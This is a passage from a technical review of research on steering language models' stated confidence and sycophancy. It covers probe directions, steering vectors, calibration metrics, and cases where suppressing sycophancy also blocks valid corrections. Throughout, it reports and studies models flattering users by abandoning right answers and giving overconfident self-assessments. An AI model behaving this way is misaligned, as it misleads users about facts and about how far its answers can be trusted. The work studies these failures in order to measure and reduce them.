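| Correctness R² left after removing the confidence directions | 72% to 96% |

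These checks largely resolve the objection. Removing a target's own ten directions reduced its R² to about zero, so those directions captured the relevant information. Removing the other target's directions reduced it far less.

The separation isn't complete, though. Removing the confidence directions reduced the correctness probe's R² by up to 28%. The correctness signal was also much weaker in this analysis, which used matched activations for both targets. Independently of confidence, it explained only 0.17 to 0.28 of the variance, compared with an R² of 0.55 for the main probe.

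### The reversal when a model solves and rates together

When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the two difference-of-means directions opposed each other in every layer, with the cosine reaching −0.63 at layer 15. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect". They suggest that the network treats signs of effort as engagement instead of difficulty, which raises confidence on the problems it is most likely to get wrong. The two headline figures, +0.26 and −0.63, come from different layers, so the gap between them isn't the change at any single layer.

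The experiment also doesn't fully support the name. This prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. At most, the reversal reflects the instruction to solve the problem.

The conditions also differ in where the last token falls. The rate-only prompt ends at "Confidence:", just before the network produces a number, while the joint prompt ends with instructions about the final answer. Some of the reversal may come from reading activations at different points in the task.

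A third property, such as problem length, could also produce a strongly negative cosine. If longer problems receive higher ratings but fewer right answers under the joint prompt, length would contribute to both directions with opposite signs. The ratings would be misleading, but not because of the reasoning. Repeating the comparison among problems of similar length would test this.

Miao and Ungar also found that steering confidence lowered the model's accuracy when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same run. They therefore collect the rating in a separate run in their calibration method.

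### Lowering confidence in two dimensions

If the directions are separate, making a model less confident needn't make its confidence more informative. Imagine a residual stream with only two entries, $(a, c)$. The first tracks how likely the answer is to be right, and the second sets the rating, at 10 points per unit. Here are four invented answers:

| Outcome | $(a, c)$ | Rating | Rating after subtracting (0, 3.5) | Rating if $c$ is set to $5+a$ |
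|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (3, 9) | 90 | 55 | 80 |
| Right | (2, 8) | 80 | 45 | 70 |
| Wrong | (−2, 9) | 90 | 55 | 30 |
| Wrong | (−3, 8) | 80 | 45 | 20 |
| Average rating | | 85 | 50 | 50 |
| AUROC | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Subtracting 3.5 along the confidence direction brings the average rating down to 50, which matches the model's accuracy. But it lowers the ratings of right and wrong answers by the same 35 points, so AUROC doesn't change. The correctness information in $a$ still isn't reflected in the rating.

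In general, if the network computes the rating by taking the dot product of the activation $h$ with a vector $r$, adding a steering vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ gives

$$r\cdot(h+\alpha v)=r\cdot h+\alpha\,(r\cdot v)$$

The last term is the same for every answer, whatever the angle between the confidence and correctness directions, because steering adds the same vector each time. Steering along $a$ instead wouldn't change the ratings in this example, because the two directions are at right angles.

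Real networks aren't linear, and ratings can't exceed 100, so the same vector may lower some ratings more than others. But if the rating always rises with $c$, steering along $c$ can't reverse the order of two answers. It can only create ties, for example by pushing several ratings to zero.

The last column shows that a shift depending on $a$ would help. Miao and Ungar's two-stage method applies such a shift by using the correctness probe to choose a steering strength for each question.

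### Orthogonal directions can still give informative ratings

Stated confidence partly separates right answers from wrong ones. For Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.71 with verbal categories and 0.73 with ratings from 0 to 100. They also measured 0.65 for Qwen2.5-7B, the model family and size that Miao and Ungar used for their main figures.

These results are consistent with the geometry, because readings along orthogonal directions can be correlated, as in the earlier example of two probes with a cosine of 0. If the two wrong answers in the table were at (−2, 6) and (−3, 5), their ratings would be 60 and 50. The axes would still be at right angles, but AUROC would be 1. AUROC depends on whether answers with a high $a$ also tend to have a high $c$.

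The subspace checks found such a correlation, with a maximum of 0.23 to 0.36 in most layers. Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 between rating and correctness, given its accuracy of 77.4% and assuming normally distributed ratings. The two findings are therefore compatible. Ratings can be moderately informative about correctness even if most of their variation comes from something else, such as the readiness to commit to an answer that Kumaran describes.

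How closely the directions align also seems to vary between models. Kumaran compared difference-of-means vectors for stated confidence and for the probability of the chosen answer token. Their cosine was about 0.80 at layer 32 of Gemma 3 27B, but only 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers of Gemma 4 31B. Token probability isn't the same as correctness, but it predicts correctness better than stated confidence does in these models. Stated confidence and the evidence for an answer therefore can't generally be described as nearly orthogonal.

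### Uncertainty and factual recall

*SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion from Miao and Ungar. Teplica, Liu and colleagues report that a model's uncertainty arises in the same parts of the network as its factual answers. They trained probes on the last-layer activations of eight models, with 2 to 13 billion parameters, to predict how often each model would answer a question correctly.

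They then erased the subject of a question, such as the name in "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?", by setting its input vectors to zero. Next, they restored the original activation at one position and layer at a time and recorded the probability of the right answer's first token and the probe's output. If the same parts of the network produce both, a restoration that recovers half of the lost answer probability should also recover half of the lost probe output. This rule predicted the answer probability with an R² above 0.6 in most cases. It predicted better than a version with shuffled locations, at the 5% significance level, in 403 of 414 tests. The fit was weaker when they ablated whole attention or MLP layers, with a median R² of 0.33.

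The tests show more overlap than chance would produce, but they don't show that the parts are the same. More importantly, "uncertainty" here means the output of a probe, and the models never stated their confidence. The last layer contains the results of factual recall, so damage to recall should also change the output of a probe trained to predict correctness from that layer.

*SCIURus* therefore provides evidence about Miao and Ungar's correctness direction but does not show where stated confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues combine the two results in the same way, proposing that the components in their confidence circuit are poorly aligned with those that handle facts.

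Even the correctness probe does not always track the model's recall. In a question about who owns Google Street View, restoring the word "Google" raised the probe's estimate that the model would be right, but made the right answer, which is also "Google", less likely.

### Is overconfidence a failure to use available information?

Simple logic stories give the clearest example of a readout failure. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) told Qwen3-4B that a pencil was in one of three boxes, ruled out one box, and asked whether the pencil was in a particular one of the other two. The model should express uncertainty. Across 300 cases, it wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when completing a sentence, where it could write "might". It failed to answer "I don't know" 27% of the time. When asked for a rating from 1 to 5, it gave a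 5 in 80% of cases.

The model evidently had the relevant information, because it used that information when choosing words. Mazzaccara and colleagues think certainty is the default output and a few internal features override it. They identified 20 features that promote words such as "might" and tripled their activity in cases where the model had been overconfident. This corrected 30 of 82 failures to abstain, but only 1 of 241 ratings. However, a model could write 5 because it is sure the question has no definite answer.

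Evidence from sparse autoencoders is less direct. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) found features in Llama-3.1-8B that were more active on wrong answers but unrelated to the spread of the model's answer probabilities. Suppressing such features one at a time changed accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points on average. The researchers didn't measure stated confidence. The category is also unstable, since only 7.5% of these features stayed in it when the researchers defined confident and uncertain answers more loosely.

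If a model has a readout failure on factual questions, its activations must contain more information about correctness than its ratings do. Kumaran's results for Gemma 4 31B come close to testing this. A probe on activations just after the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66, and combining two kinds of stated confidence with token probability worked about as well. The probe therefore found little information about correctness that wasn't already available from the model's outputs.

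Stated confidence leaves out some of the information in token probabilities. In four models that didn't write out their reasoning, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 on two sets of questions, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for verbal categories. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) likewise reports that the entropy of a model's token probabilities separates right from wrong answers much better than its stated confidence does.

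Overconfidence on factual questions is therefore partly a readout failure, but Miao and Ungar go too far in ruling out a lack of knowledge. If the best linear probe reaches only 0.66, even a perfect readout of that signal would often rate a wrong answer above a right one. However, missing knowledge about individual answers can't explain why the average rating is too high, because a model could give its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

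## Steering against sycophancy

A fixed steering vector changes the activations in the same way whatever the question. Steering against overconfidence therefore tends to lower the model's stated confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Steering against sycophancy has a similar problem, because a vector that makes a model less likely to give in also acts when the user has found a real mistake.

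### How stubbornness lowers the sycophancy rate

Suppose users challenge 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong, and supply the right answer whenever they challenge a wrong one. The table compares an unsteered model with two hypothetical steering vectors.

| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Sycophancy rate | Right after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 40% | 65 |
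| Stubborn vector | 5 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 10% | 55 |
| Selective vector | 5 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 10% | 80 |

Both vectors cut the sycophancy rate from 40% to 10%. But the stubborn vector preserves 15 right answers and blocks 25 good corrections, leaving the model with 10 fewer right answers than it had without steering. A test in which every user is wrong wouldn't distinguish the two vectors.

Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are right, $s$ the sycophancy rate, and $c$ the share of wrong answers that the model corrects. The share of right answers after the challenge is

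$$p(1-s)+(1-p)\,c$$

Most steering studies report $s$ but not $c$. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) similarly argues that making an audio model adopt fewer of its users' suggestions, good or bad, is enough to lower its sycophancy score.

The stubborn vector lowers $s$ by 0.3 and $c$ by 0.5, so it raises accuracy only if $0.3p>0.5(1-p)$, or $p>0.625$. For a model that was right 80% of the time at first, it would raise the number of right answers from 62 to 76 out of 100.

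The harm from stubbornness also depends on what users contribute. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B with four scripted objections, none of which contained the right answer. The models changed right answers to wrong ones about 42% of the time and corrected wrong answers only about 13% of the time. At those rates, a model would be more accurate if it never changed its mind, as long as it was initially right on more than about a quarter of the questions. But *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that even an empty challenge helps models correct themselves if they can reason before answering again, and that steering against sycophancy suppresses some of these corrections.

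### The first steering vectors

The earliest of these experiments used questions about opinions. *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, a blog post from the summer of 2023, sampled 5,000 pairs of texts from the dataset by Perez and colleagues. Both texts in a pair contain the same user biography and question, but one ends with the letter of the answer the user would like and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The steering vector was the average difference between the two texts' activations at the last token, at layer 29 of 32 in the base model Llama-2-7B.

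Subtracting this vector improved the model's answers on TruthfulQA, and adding it made them worse. When asked where fortune cookies come from, the model answered "China" with the vector added, and replied that no one knows for sure with it subtracted. These questions contain no user opinion, so the post concludes that siding with a user and repeating a popular misconception partly share a cause. A commenter argued that TruthfulQA questions often have two obvious answers, the popular one and the literal truth, so steering in almost any direction might switch the model from one to the other. They suggested trying unrelated vectors as a control.

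A follow-up post in August, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, repeated the experiment on the chat version of the model. It also described the stubbornness problem, in which subtracting the vector made the model more disagreeable and this occasionally caused factual errors. The post's example is weak because both the steered and unsteered models denied that all positive numbers are positive.

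*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a standard method, usually called CAA. Each pair of prompts contains the same two-option question and differs only in the final letter, A or B. The researchers averaged the differences in activations at that letter and added the resulting vector at every token position after the user's prompt. They steered seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy.

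Panickssery and colleagues found the strongest effects at layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter chat model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one. The August post had reported little effect from steering between layers 10 and 20 of the same 7-billion model, except at layer 15, and used layers 21 to 28 instead. Part of the disagreement may come from steering strength, since Panickssery and colleagues used the same multipliers at every layer and note that the best strength may differ between layers. The layer where steering works best is therefore poor evidence of where sycophancy arises.

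Steering had a small effect on sycophancy in multiple-choice answers. In the 13-billion model, the average probability of the user's preferred option was 0.63 without steering and 0.56 with the vector subtracted. Adding the vector should have raised the probability but lowered it to 0.60. The effect was larger on a measure of willingness to be modified, which subtraction lowered from 0.57 to 0.45 and addition raised to 0.83. A system prompt against sycophancy lowered the sycophancy score to 0.60 by itself and to 0.55 when combined with subtraction.

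Steering affected open-ended answers more consistently. GPT-4 rated the 7-billion-parameter model's sycophancy on a ten-point scale. The average was 0.58 without steering, 1.26 with the vector added and 0.26 with it subtracted. The unsteered model was hardly sycophantic on these questions, so there was little to remove. Fine-tuning it on the letters of non-sycophantic answers left the open-ended score at 0.58, so in this case steering carried over to free text better than training did.

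Subtracting the sycophancy vector also slightly improved TruthfulQA scores. On MMLU, Panickssery and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter model two options per question and recorded the average probability it assigned to the right one, so guessing would score 0.50. Subtracting the vector lowered this average from 0.63 to 0.58. That drop removes more than a third of the model's margin over guessing, though they describe the effect as insignificant.

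A model can get the best score on the multiple-choice test simply by always disagreeing with the user. When Yang and colleagues steered their own models, they used this kind of test and checked whether sycophancy had dropped or the models had only become less likely to answer "Agree". They reversed the order of the options, steered only the prompt or only the reply, and injected random vectors of the same size.

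### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, a method from Anthropic that automates the choice of examples. A pipeline takes a plain-language description of a trait, generates responses with and without the trait, filters them, and computes a vector from the activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the final vector comes from the layer with the strongest steering effect.

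Subtracting the sycophancy vector while the model runs makes its replies less sycophantic. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that strong steering of this kind also lowered accuracy on MMLU. In *MONICA*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested persona steering as a baseline on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning, using MMLU questions with hints towards a wrong answer. Persona steering also lowered the accuracy of this model's final answers for three of the four kinds of hint, in one case from 46% to 38%. The accuracy of the answers in the reasoning itself fell by about 40% relative to the unsteered model.

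The alternative is to steer during training. Fine-tuning a model on conversations that contain a lot of agreement would normally shift its weights towards sycophancy. If developers add the sycophancy vector to the activations during fine-tuning, the vector supplies that shift, so the weights need to change less to fit the examples. The developers then remove the vector when training ends. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that this preserved MMLU accuracy better than steering afterwards. This method can stop a model from picking up more sycophancy, but it does not necessarily remove the sycophancy the model already has. If the vector partly represents agreement in general, it might also keep the model from learning to accept good corrections.

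Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, moved these experiments to larger models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They compared a CAA vector for sycophancy with vectors for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, which other researchers had extracted without sycophancy data. In the test, the user states a view on a philosophical question and the model picks one of two options. Gemma sided with the user 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%.

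The vectors for the three critical roles had on average 68% of the CAA vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen, measured as the change in the log-probability advantage of the user's option. In Gemma, the Skeptic vector lowered the rate of agreement by 9.6 percentage points and the CAA vector by 8.9. The role vectors were almost at right angles to the CAA vector. Random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy considerably in Qwen, so some of the effect in that model may come from general disturbance.

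Kelkar and colleagues present this as encouraging for reusing vectors, but it also exposes a weakness in the test. A devil's advocate argues against whatever the other person thinks, and in Qwen the devil's advocate vector reduced the sycophancy measure slightly more than the vector built for that purpose. The measure evidently can't distinguish a model with independent judgement from a contrarian one.

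They checked for contrarian behaviour on 16 factual claims, half of them true. Qwen gave the correct fact every time, both without steering and with the CAA, Skeptic and Judge vectors. The Devil's Advocate vector left three cases unresolved. No errors in 16 claims is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 17%, and the facts were simple. The check didn't cover cases where the model is wrong and the user corrects it.

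### Removing the words that push towards agreement

Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, build the vector from the words that most influence a sycophantic answer. Their prompts combine a multiple-choice question from MMLU with an invented expert who endorses a wrong option. They use averaged gradients, much as EAP-IG does, to find the five tokens that most raise the logit of the model's choice. They then replace these tokens with padding and record how the activation at the last position changes:

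$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(h_i^{\text{full prompt}}-h_i^{\text{tokens removed}}\bigr),\qquad \tilde h=h+\alpha v$$

The average covers up to 50 sycophantic answers. The method adds $\alpha v$ to the activation at layer 24 or 28, with $\alpha$ set to 5 or 7, then rescales the activation to its original length.

Across five models with 8 billion parameters and six prompt layouts, the share of answers that matched the expert's wrong claim fell in all 30 combinations. It fell most in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 96.1% to 25.1%. For four of the five models, the lowest share was between 24.3% and 25.3%. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this convergence as a sign that the models had largely stopped deferring to authority.

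A simpler explanation is that the steered models were guessing. Each question appears three times, once with each wrong option as the expert's claim. A model that ignored the claim would give the same answer all three times. If that answer is right, it never matches the claim, and if it is wrong, it matches exactly once. With accuracy $a$, such a model would therefore score

$$\text{rate}=\frac{1-a}{3}$$

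If a model ignored the expert, it would score about 12% with an accuracy of 65%, and 25% with an accuracy of 25%, which is chance with four options. A more accurate model that still defers sometimes could also score 25%, but then there would be little reason for so many results to be near that value. Three settings across two models gave exactly 24.3%, as would happen if the steered models always chose the same letter. The accuracy after steering would settle the question, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report it.

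The published formula subtracts activations without the influential tokens from activations with them, so adding the resulting vector should strengthen those tokens' influence. If the experiments followed this formula, disruption is the most likely reason agreement fell. The five tokens also may have nothing to do with the expert. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the first token of the prompt had the highest score in 37% of responses.

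### Features that rise with the degree of sycophancy

Two replies chosen to contrast agreement with its absence may also differ in length or tone. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, try to filter out such differences with graded examples. They have a model write a neutral reply, then rewrite it three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so. They decompose the activations at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B with a sparse autoencoder and keep only features whose average activity never falls as sycophancy increases, or never falls as it decreases. To reduce sycophancy, they either set the selected features to zero or push them down.

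The results on 50 scenarios use three dimensions of the ELEPHANT benchmark, where a lower score means less social sycophancy.

| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Best cascading features, set to zero | 0.33 |
| Best system prompt | 0.33 |
| Persona vectors | 0.43 |
| Ordinary contrastive features | 0.45 |

The method only matched a plain instruction. Its lead over persona vectors is about twice the standard error, if the spreads in the paper are standard deviations. This is weak evidence that the method is better than persona vectors, because its score of 0.33 came from the best of ten versions the researchers tried on the same scenarios. The other nine scored between 0.37 and 0.48.

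ELEPHANT rewards a cooler manner but doesn't directly reward disagreement about facts. In Pulipaka and colleagues' test, its validation scorer flagged every warm but correct reply. Some of the selected features are also about manner, with automatic labels that include "formal honorific salutations across multiple languages" and submissive actions in role-play. Removing them could make a model's tone less deferential without changing its willingness to accept a false claim.

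### Steering while the model reasons

MONICA, the method by Hu and colleagues, varies the strength of steering as a model writes out its reasoning. After every few sentences, a probe reads the average activation $\bar h$ over the latest tokens and computes a "sycophantic drift score":

$$\text{SDS}=\sigma(w\cdot\bar h+b)$$

Steering starts at a minimum strength $\alpha_{\min}$. When the highest score among the monitored layers passes a threshold, the strength for the following tokens becomes

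$$\alpha'=\alpha_{\min}+(\alpha_{\max}-\alpha_{\min})\,\overline{\text{SDS}}$$

where $\overline{\text{SDS}}$ is the average over those layers. With a range from 0.2 to 1.0 and an average score of 0.75, for example, the strength would rise to 0.8. The steering vector is a difference of means between sycophantic and other passages of reasoning.

Two later studies support acting during the reply. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction that predicts, before the second answer begins, whether a model will give in. In a pilot with 52 conversations, a difference-of-means direction seemed to work, with an AUROC of 0.81, but it was no better than chance on held-out questions. With more data, the held-out AUROC reached only 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama. Both models are very small, so a usable direction may exist in larger ones.

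Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied four reasoning models with up to 8 billion parameters. To find sentences that commit a model to the user's wrong answer, they regenerated the rest of the reasoning with and without each sentence. Probes detected such a sentence with 55–68% accuracy at the end of the prompt, before it was written, and with 73–78% accuracy by the end of the sentence, where chance is 50%. Much of the commitment therefore seems to form during the reasoning, although the sentence's own wording could explain some of the later signal.

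Hu and colleagues tested three reasoning models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used four kinds of hint. One was a user's suggestion, and following the others, such as leaked metadata, isn't sycophancy in the usual sense. The table shows averages across the three models for cases where a user suggested a wrong answer. AIME is a mathematics competition for school students.

| Method | AIME right | AIME matched user | MMLU right | MMLU matched user |
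|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONICA | 43.8% | 13.7% | 42.7% | 34.2% |
| Persona vectors | 32.8% | 8.3% | 39.7% | 36.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 29.4% | 9.4% | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Self-reflection | 36.8% | 12.6% | 37.9% | 33.8% |
| Majority of five answers | 33.3% | 4.6% | 42.6% | 37.9% |

Counting right answers is better than counting disagreements with the user, because a model can't score well just by avoiding the user's option. On AIME, MONICA had the highest accuracy but also matched the user's wrong answer most often, so its advantage there can't come from resisting users more. It may have reached a final answer more often.

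Every hint in these tests was wrong, so the tests don't measure whether the model still accepts valid corrections from users. Varying the steering strength would protect such corrections only if the probe could distinguish justified from unjustified agreement. Its training data didn't require this distinction, because the sycophantic examples came from reasoning that followed a wrong hint and the others from reasoning that resisted one. A sentence such as "the user says C, so I will go with C" would probably raise the probe's sycophancy score even when C is right.

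### Tests that include users who are right

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested a steering vector on both sides of 25 topics. In one conversation, a user told Llama-3-8B-Instruct that cats are better than dogs, and in another that dogs are better than cats. In another pair of conversations, the user said the earth is flat in one and round in the other. If the model agrees with both sides of a question of taste, that is good evidence of sycophancy, because a model with a stable preference would reject one of them.

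Buchan built the vector from the difference between disagreeing and agreeing activations at layer 8. Steering reduced agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, and by 14% to 20% on factually correct statements, such as that the earth is round. The effect was therefore partly selective. Sycophantic and factual agreement occupied mostly different subspaces of the activations, but the vector overlapped equally with both. A test with only false statements would have missed the drop in agreement with true ones, because the model rarely agreed with false statements even without steering.

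Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) make the most thorough comparison in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They measured how often a model abandons a right answer when a user proposes a wrong one, and how often it corrects a wrong answer after reading a note with supporting evidence. They presented the note either as a reference or as the user's own claim. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5% of its right answers and, when the note was presented as a reference, corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones.

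They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation to keep right answers under pressure. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Question set | Right answers abandoned | Corrected after reference | Corrected after user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| PopQA (little-known facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| EX-FEVER (fact checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
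| AQuA (arithmetic) | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

On fact checking, the training blocked far more good corrections than it prevented mistakes, in percentage terms. On PopQA, it reduced mistakes and increased good corrections, so the trade-off is common but not inevitable. The same training gave similar results on Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. Across the three models and four question sets, it always reduced unjustified reversals, but in nine of the twelve cases it also made the model less responsive to at least one form of evidence. In Qwen3-8B, which rarely gave in initially, it increased reversals on all four sets. Training on both goals together helped but didn't remove the problem.

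Steering had the same trade-off. Ma and colleagues found that the heads and MLP neurons behind the two behaviours overlap substantially and that the two steering vectors point in similar directions. They tried to separate the vectors by removing the shared part:

$$v_\perp=v_{\text{yield}}-\frac{v_{\text{yield}}\cdot v_{\text{update}}}{\|v_{\text{update}}\|^2}\,v_{\text{update}}$$

Steering with the separated vectors was more selective on TruthfulQA, especially through attention heads, but the gains were modest and varied between models. Vectors at right angles can pass through the same heads and neurons in later layers, so removing the overlap at one layer doesn't make their effects independent.

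Ordinary fine-tuning can cause the same side effect more severely. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had got wrong, with a user hesitantly suggesting the right answer. Models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections. Llama-2 accepted 75% when asked to reason step by step, but this also made it more sycophantic. When trained with the paper's own reinforcement learning method, which teaches models to reason about their uncertainty, Llama-2 accepted 72% and still resisted wrong suggestions well.

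The stubbornness problem probably also affects the strongest models, though the published evidence compares models rather than steering vectors. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* measured how often Claude models adopted a position when a user endorsed it and when a source described as reliable did. In half of the questions, the model was wrong at first and the suggestion was right. Sonnet 5 followed the user 78% of the time and the source 98%. Opus 5 followed the user only 21% of the time, but it followed the source only 27% of the time. If the test had included only mistaken users, all of Opus 5's reluctance would have counted as resistance to sycophancy.

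An intervention that distinguishes good challenges from bad ones has to depend on what the user wrote. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) does this by steering attention instead of adding a vector. It uses the model's own judgements to mark which words in the prompt exert pressure and which carry information, then weakens the influence of the pressuring words and strengthens that of the informative ones. Such a method can be only as selective as those judgements. *Room to Reconsider* similarly concludes that interventions that switch on only in certain cases are limited by how reliably the model distinguishes its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

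## Whether steering makes stated confidence more informative

Steering can bring a model's average stated confidence close to its accuracy. Users can then judge how reliable the model is overall, but to decide which answers to check, they need lower ratings on wrong answers than on right ones. Zhao and colleagues greatly reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by suppressing ten components, though giving every answer the same rating would have achieved most of the improvement. Two other methods use a probe to decide which ratings to lower, and one of them clearly makes confidence more informative.

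### Suppressing ten components

Zhao and colleagues intervened on the ten highest-ranked components of their confidence circuit. They changed the components' outputs only at the last token before the rating, after the model had answered. Mean ablation replaces each output with an average from runs that contained the true answer instead of the model's wrong one. Steering keeps the output but subtracts an average "overconfident" direction, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$. Both averages come from a small set of wrong answers, but they tested the interventions on every question, including those the model got right. The table shows the results on PopQA.

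| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B, ECE | Qwen2.5-3B, Brier | Llama-3.2-3B, ECE | Llama-3.2-3B, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Mean ablation | 0.295 | 0.244 | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Steering, $\alpha=0.3$ | 0.245 | 0.193 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| Steering, $\alpha=0.4$ | 0.166 | 0.148 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| Steering, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, $\alpha=0.6$ | 0.145 | 0.146 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
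| Steering, $\alpha=0.7$ | 0.167 | 0.166 | 0.027 | 0.163 |
| Steering, $\alpha=0.8$ | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

At the best strengths, steering cut ECE by 78% in Qwen and by 96% in Llama. ECE fell nearly as much on NQOpen, from 0.551 to 0.103 in Qwen and from 0.507 to 0.088 in Llama. It fell less on MMLU, from 0.281 to 0.188 in Qwen and from 0.171 to 0.074 in Llama.

Steering also worked in Qwen2.5-7B, whose ECE without steering was 0.647 on PopQA and 0.626 on NQOpen. A strength of 0.6 brought these down to 0.068 and 0.109. Mean ablation was less dependable, lowering ECE in the same model to 0.155 on PopQA but only to 0.615 on NQOpen.

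Stronger steering doesn't always improve calibration. In Qwen2.5-3B, expected calibration error (ECE) on PopQA falls until the steering strength reaches 0.5, then rises. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong steering disrupts other computations useful for judging confidence, or that one average direction fits individual answers poorly.

A simpler explanation is that strong steering pushes confidence below accuracy. At a strength of 0.8, Qwen's ECE and Brier score are both 0.170. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0, both scores equal its accuracy. Qwen therefore probably answered about 17% of the questions correctly and gave nearly all its answers a confidence close to 0.

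One vector can change some ratings more than others because the scale has fixed ends. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that upward steering had less effect on answers with high initial confidence because the scale stopped at 9.

### What a constant rating would score

A constant rating can have a perfect ECE, as in the earlier example of a model that always writes 0.5. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, and *CALIBER* (2026) both warn about this. Suppose a model is right on a share $p$ of its answers and always states $p$ as its confidence. Each right answer adds $(1-p)^2$ to the squared error and each wrong one adds $p^2$, so

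$$\text{Brier}=p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

After mean ablation, Llama's Brier score on PopQA was 0.161 and its ECE was 0.018. If Llama answered about 20% of the questions correctly, it could get about the same scores by stating 20% confidence on every question, which would give a Brier score of 0.16, without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Two sources support an accuracy of about 20%. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested the same model on 500 PopQA questions, with three examples in the prompt, and it got 19.2% right. The margin of error for that sample size is about 3.5 percentage points.

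The other evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues' test of temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the log-odds of every confidence value by the same number. A rating above 50% stays above 50%, however large that number is. At best, the correction brings a badly overconfident model's ratings close to 50%, which leaves an ECE of about 0.5 minus the accuracy. Llama's ECE after temperature scaling was 0.302, which implies an accuracy of about 19.8%, or slightly more if the ratings stayed somewhat above 50%.

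The same reasoning gives estimates for NQOpen. Setting a limit for MMLU doesn't require an accuracy estimate, because $p(1-p)$ is never more than 0.25. The table compares Brier scores.

| Model and questions | Estimated accuracy | Constant rating | No intervention | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 20% | 0.16 | 0.495 | 0.146 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 17% | 0.14 | 0.430 | 0.130 |
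| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 25% | 0.19 | 0.453 | 0.199 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 20% | 0.16 | 0.485 | 0.159 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | | at most 0.25 | 0.265 | 0.242 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | | at most 0.25 | 0.310 | 0.263 |

On PopQA, a constant confidence rating would achieve about 96% of the improvement in both models. On NQOpen, steering does no better than a constant rating. For Qwen on MMLU, steering does worse than always stating 50% confidence, even at the best steering strength.

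These comparisons don't prove that the steered ratings are uninformative. The Brier score combines two things, which a standard decomposition separates:

$$\text{Brier}\approx p(1-p)+\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(\bar p_b-\bar y_b)^2-\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(\bar y_b-p)^2$$

The first sum is the calibration error, with the gap in each bin squared. The second, called resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between answers with high and low ratings. A model with some resolution and some remaining calibration error can have the same Brier score as one that gives every answer the same rating.

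But when ECE is almost zero, calibration error adds little to the Brier score, so the score mostly reflects accuracy and resolution. When the steering strength for Llama on PopQA rises from 0.5 to 0.6, ECE improves from 0.063 to 0.020, but the Brier score worsens from 0.146 to 0.161. Accuracy can't have changed, because the answers were already fixed. The ratings therefore almost certainly became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which makes them less useful for deciding which answers to check, despite the better ECE.

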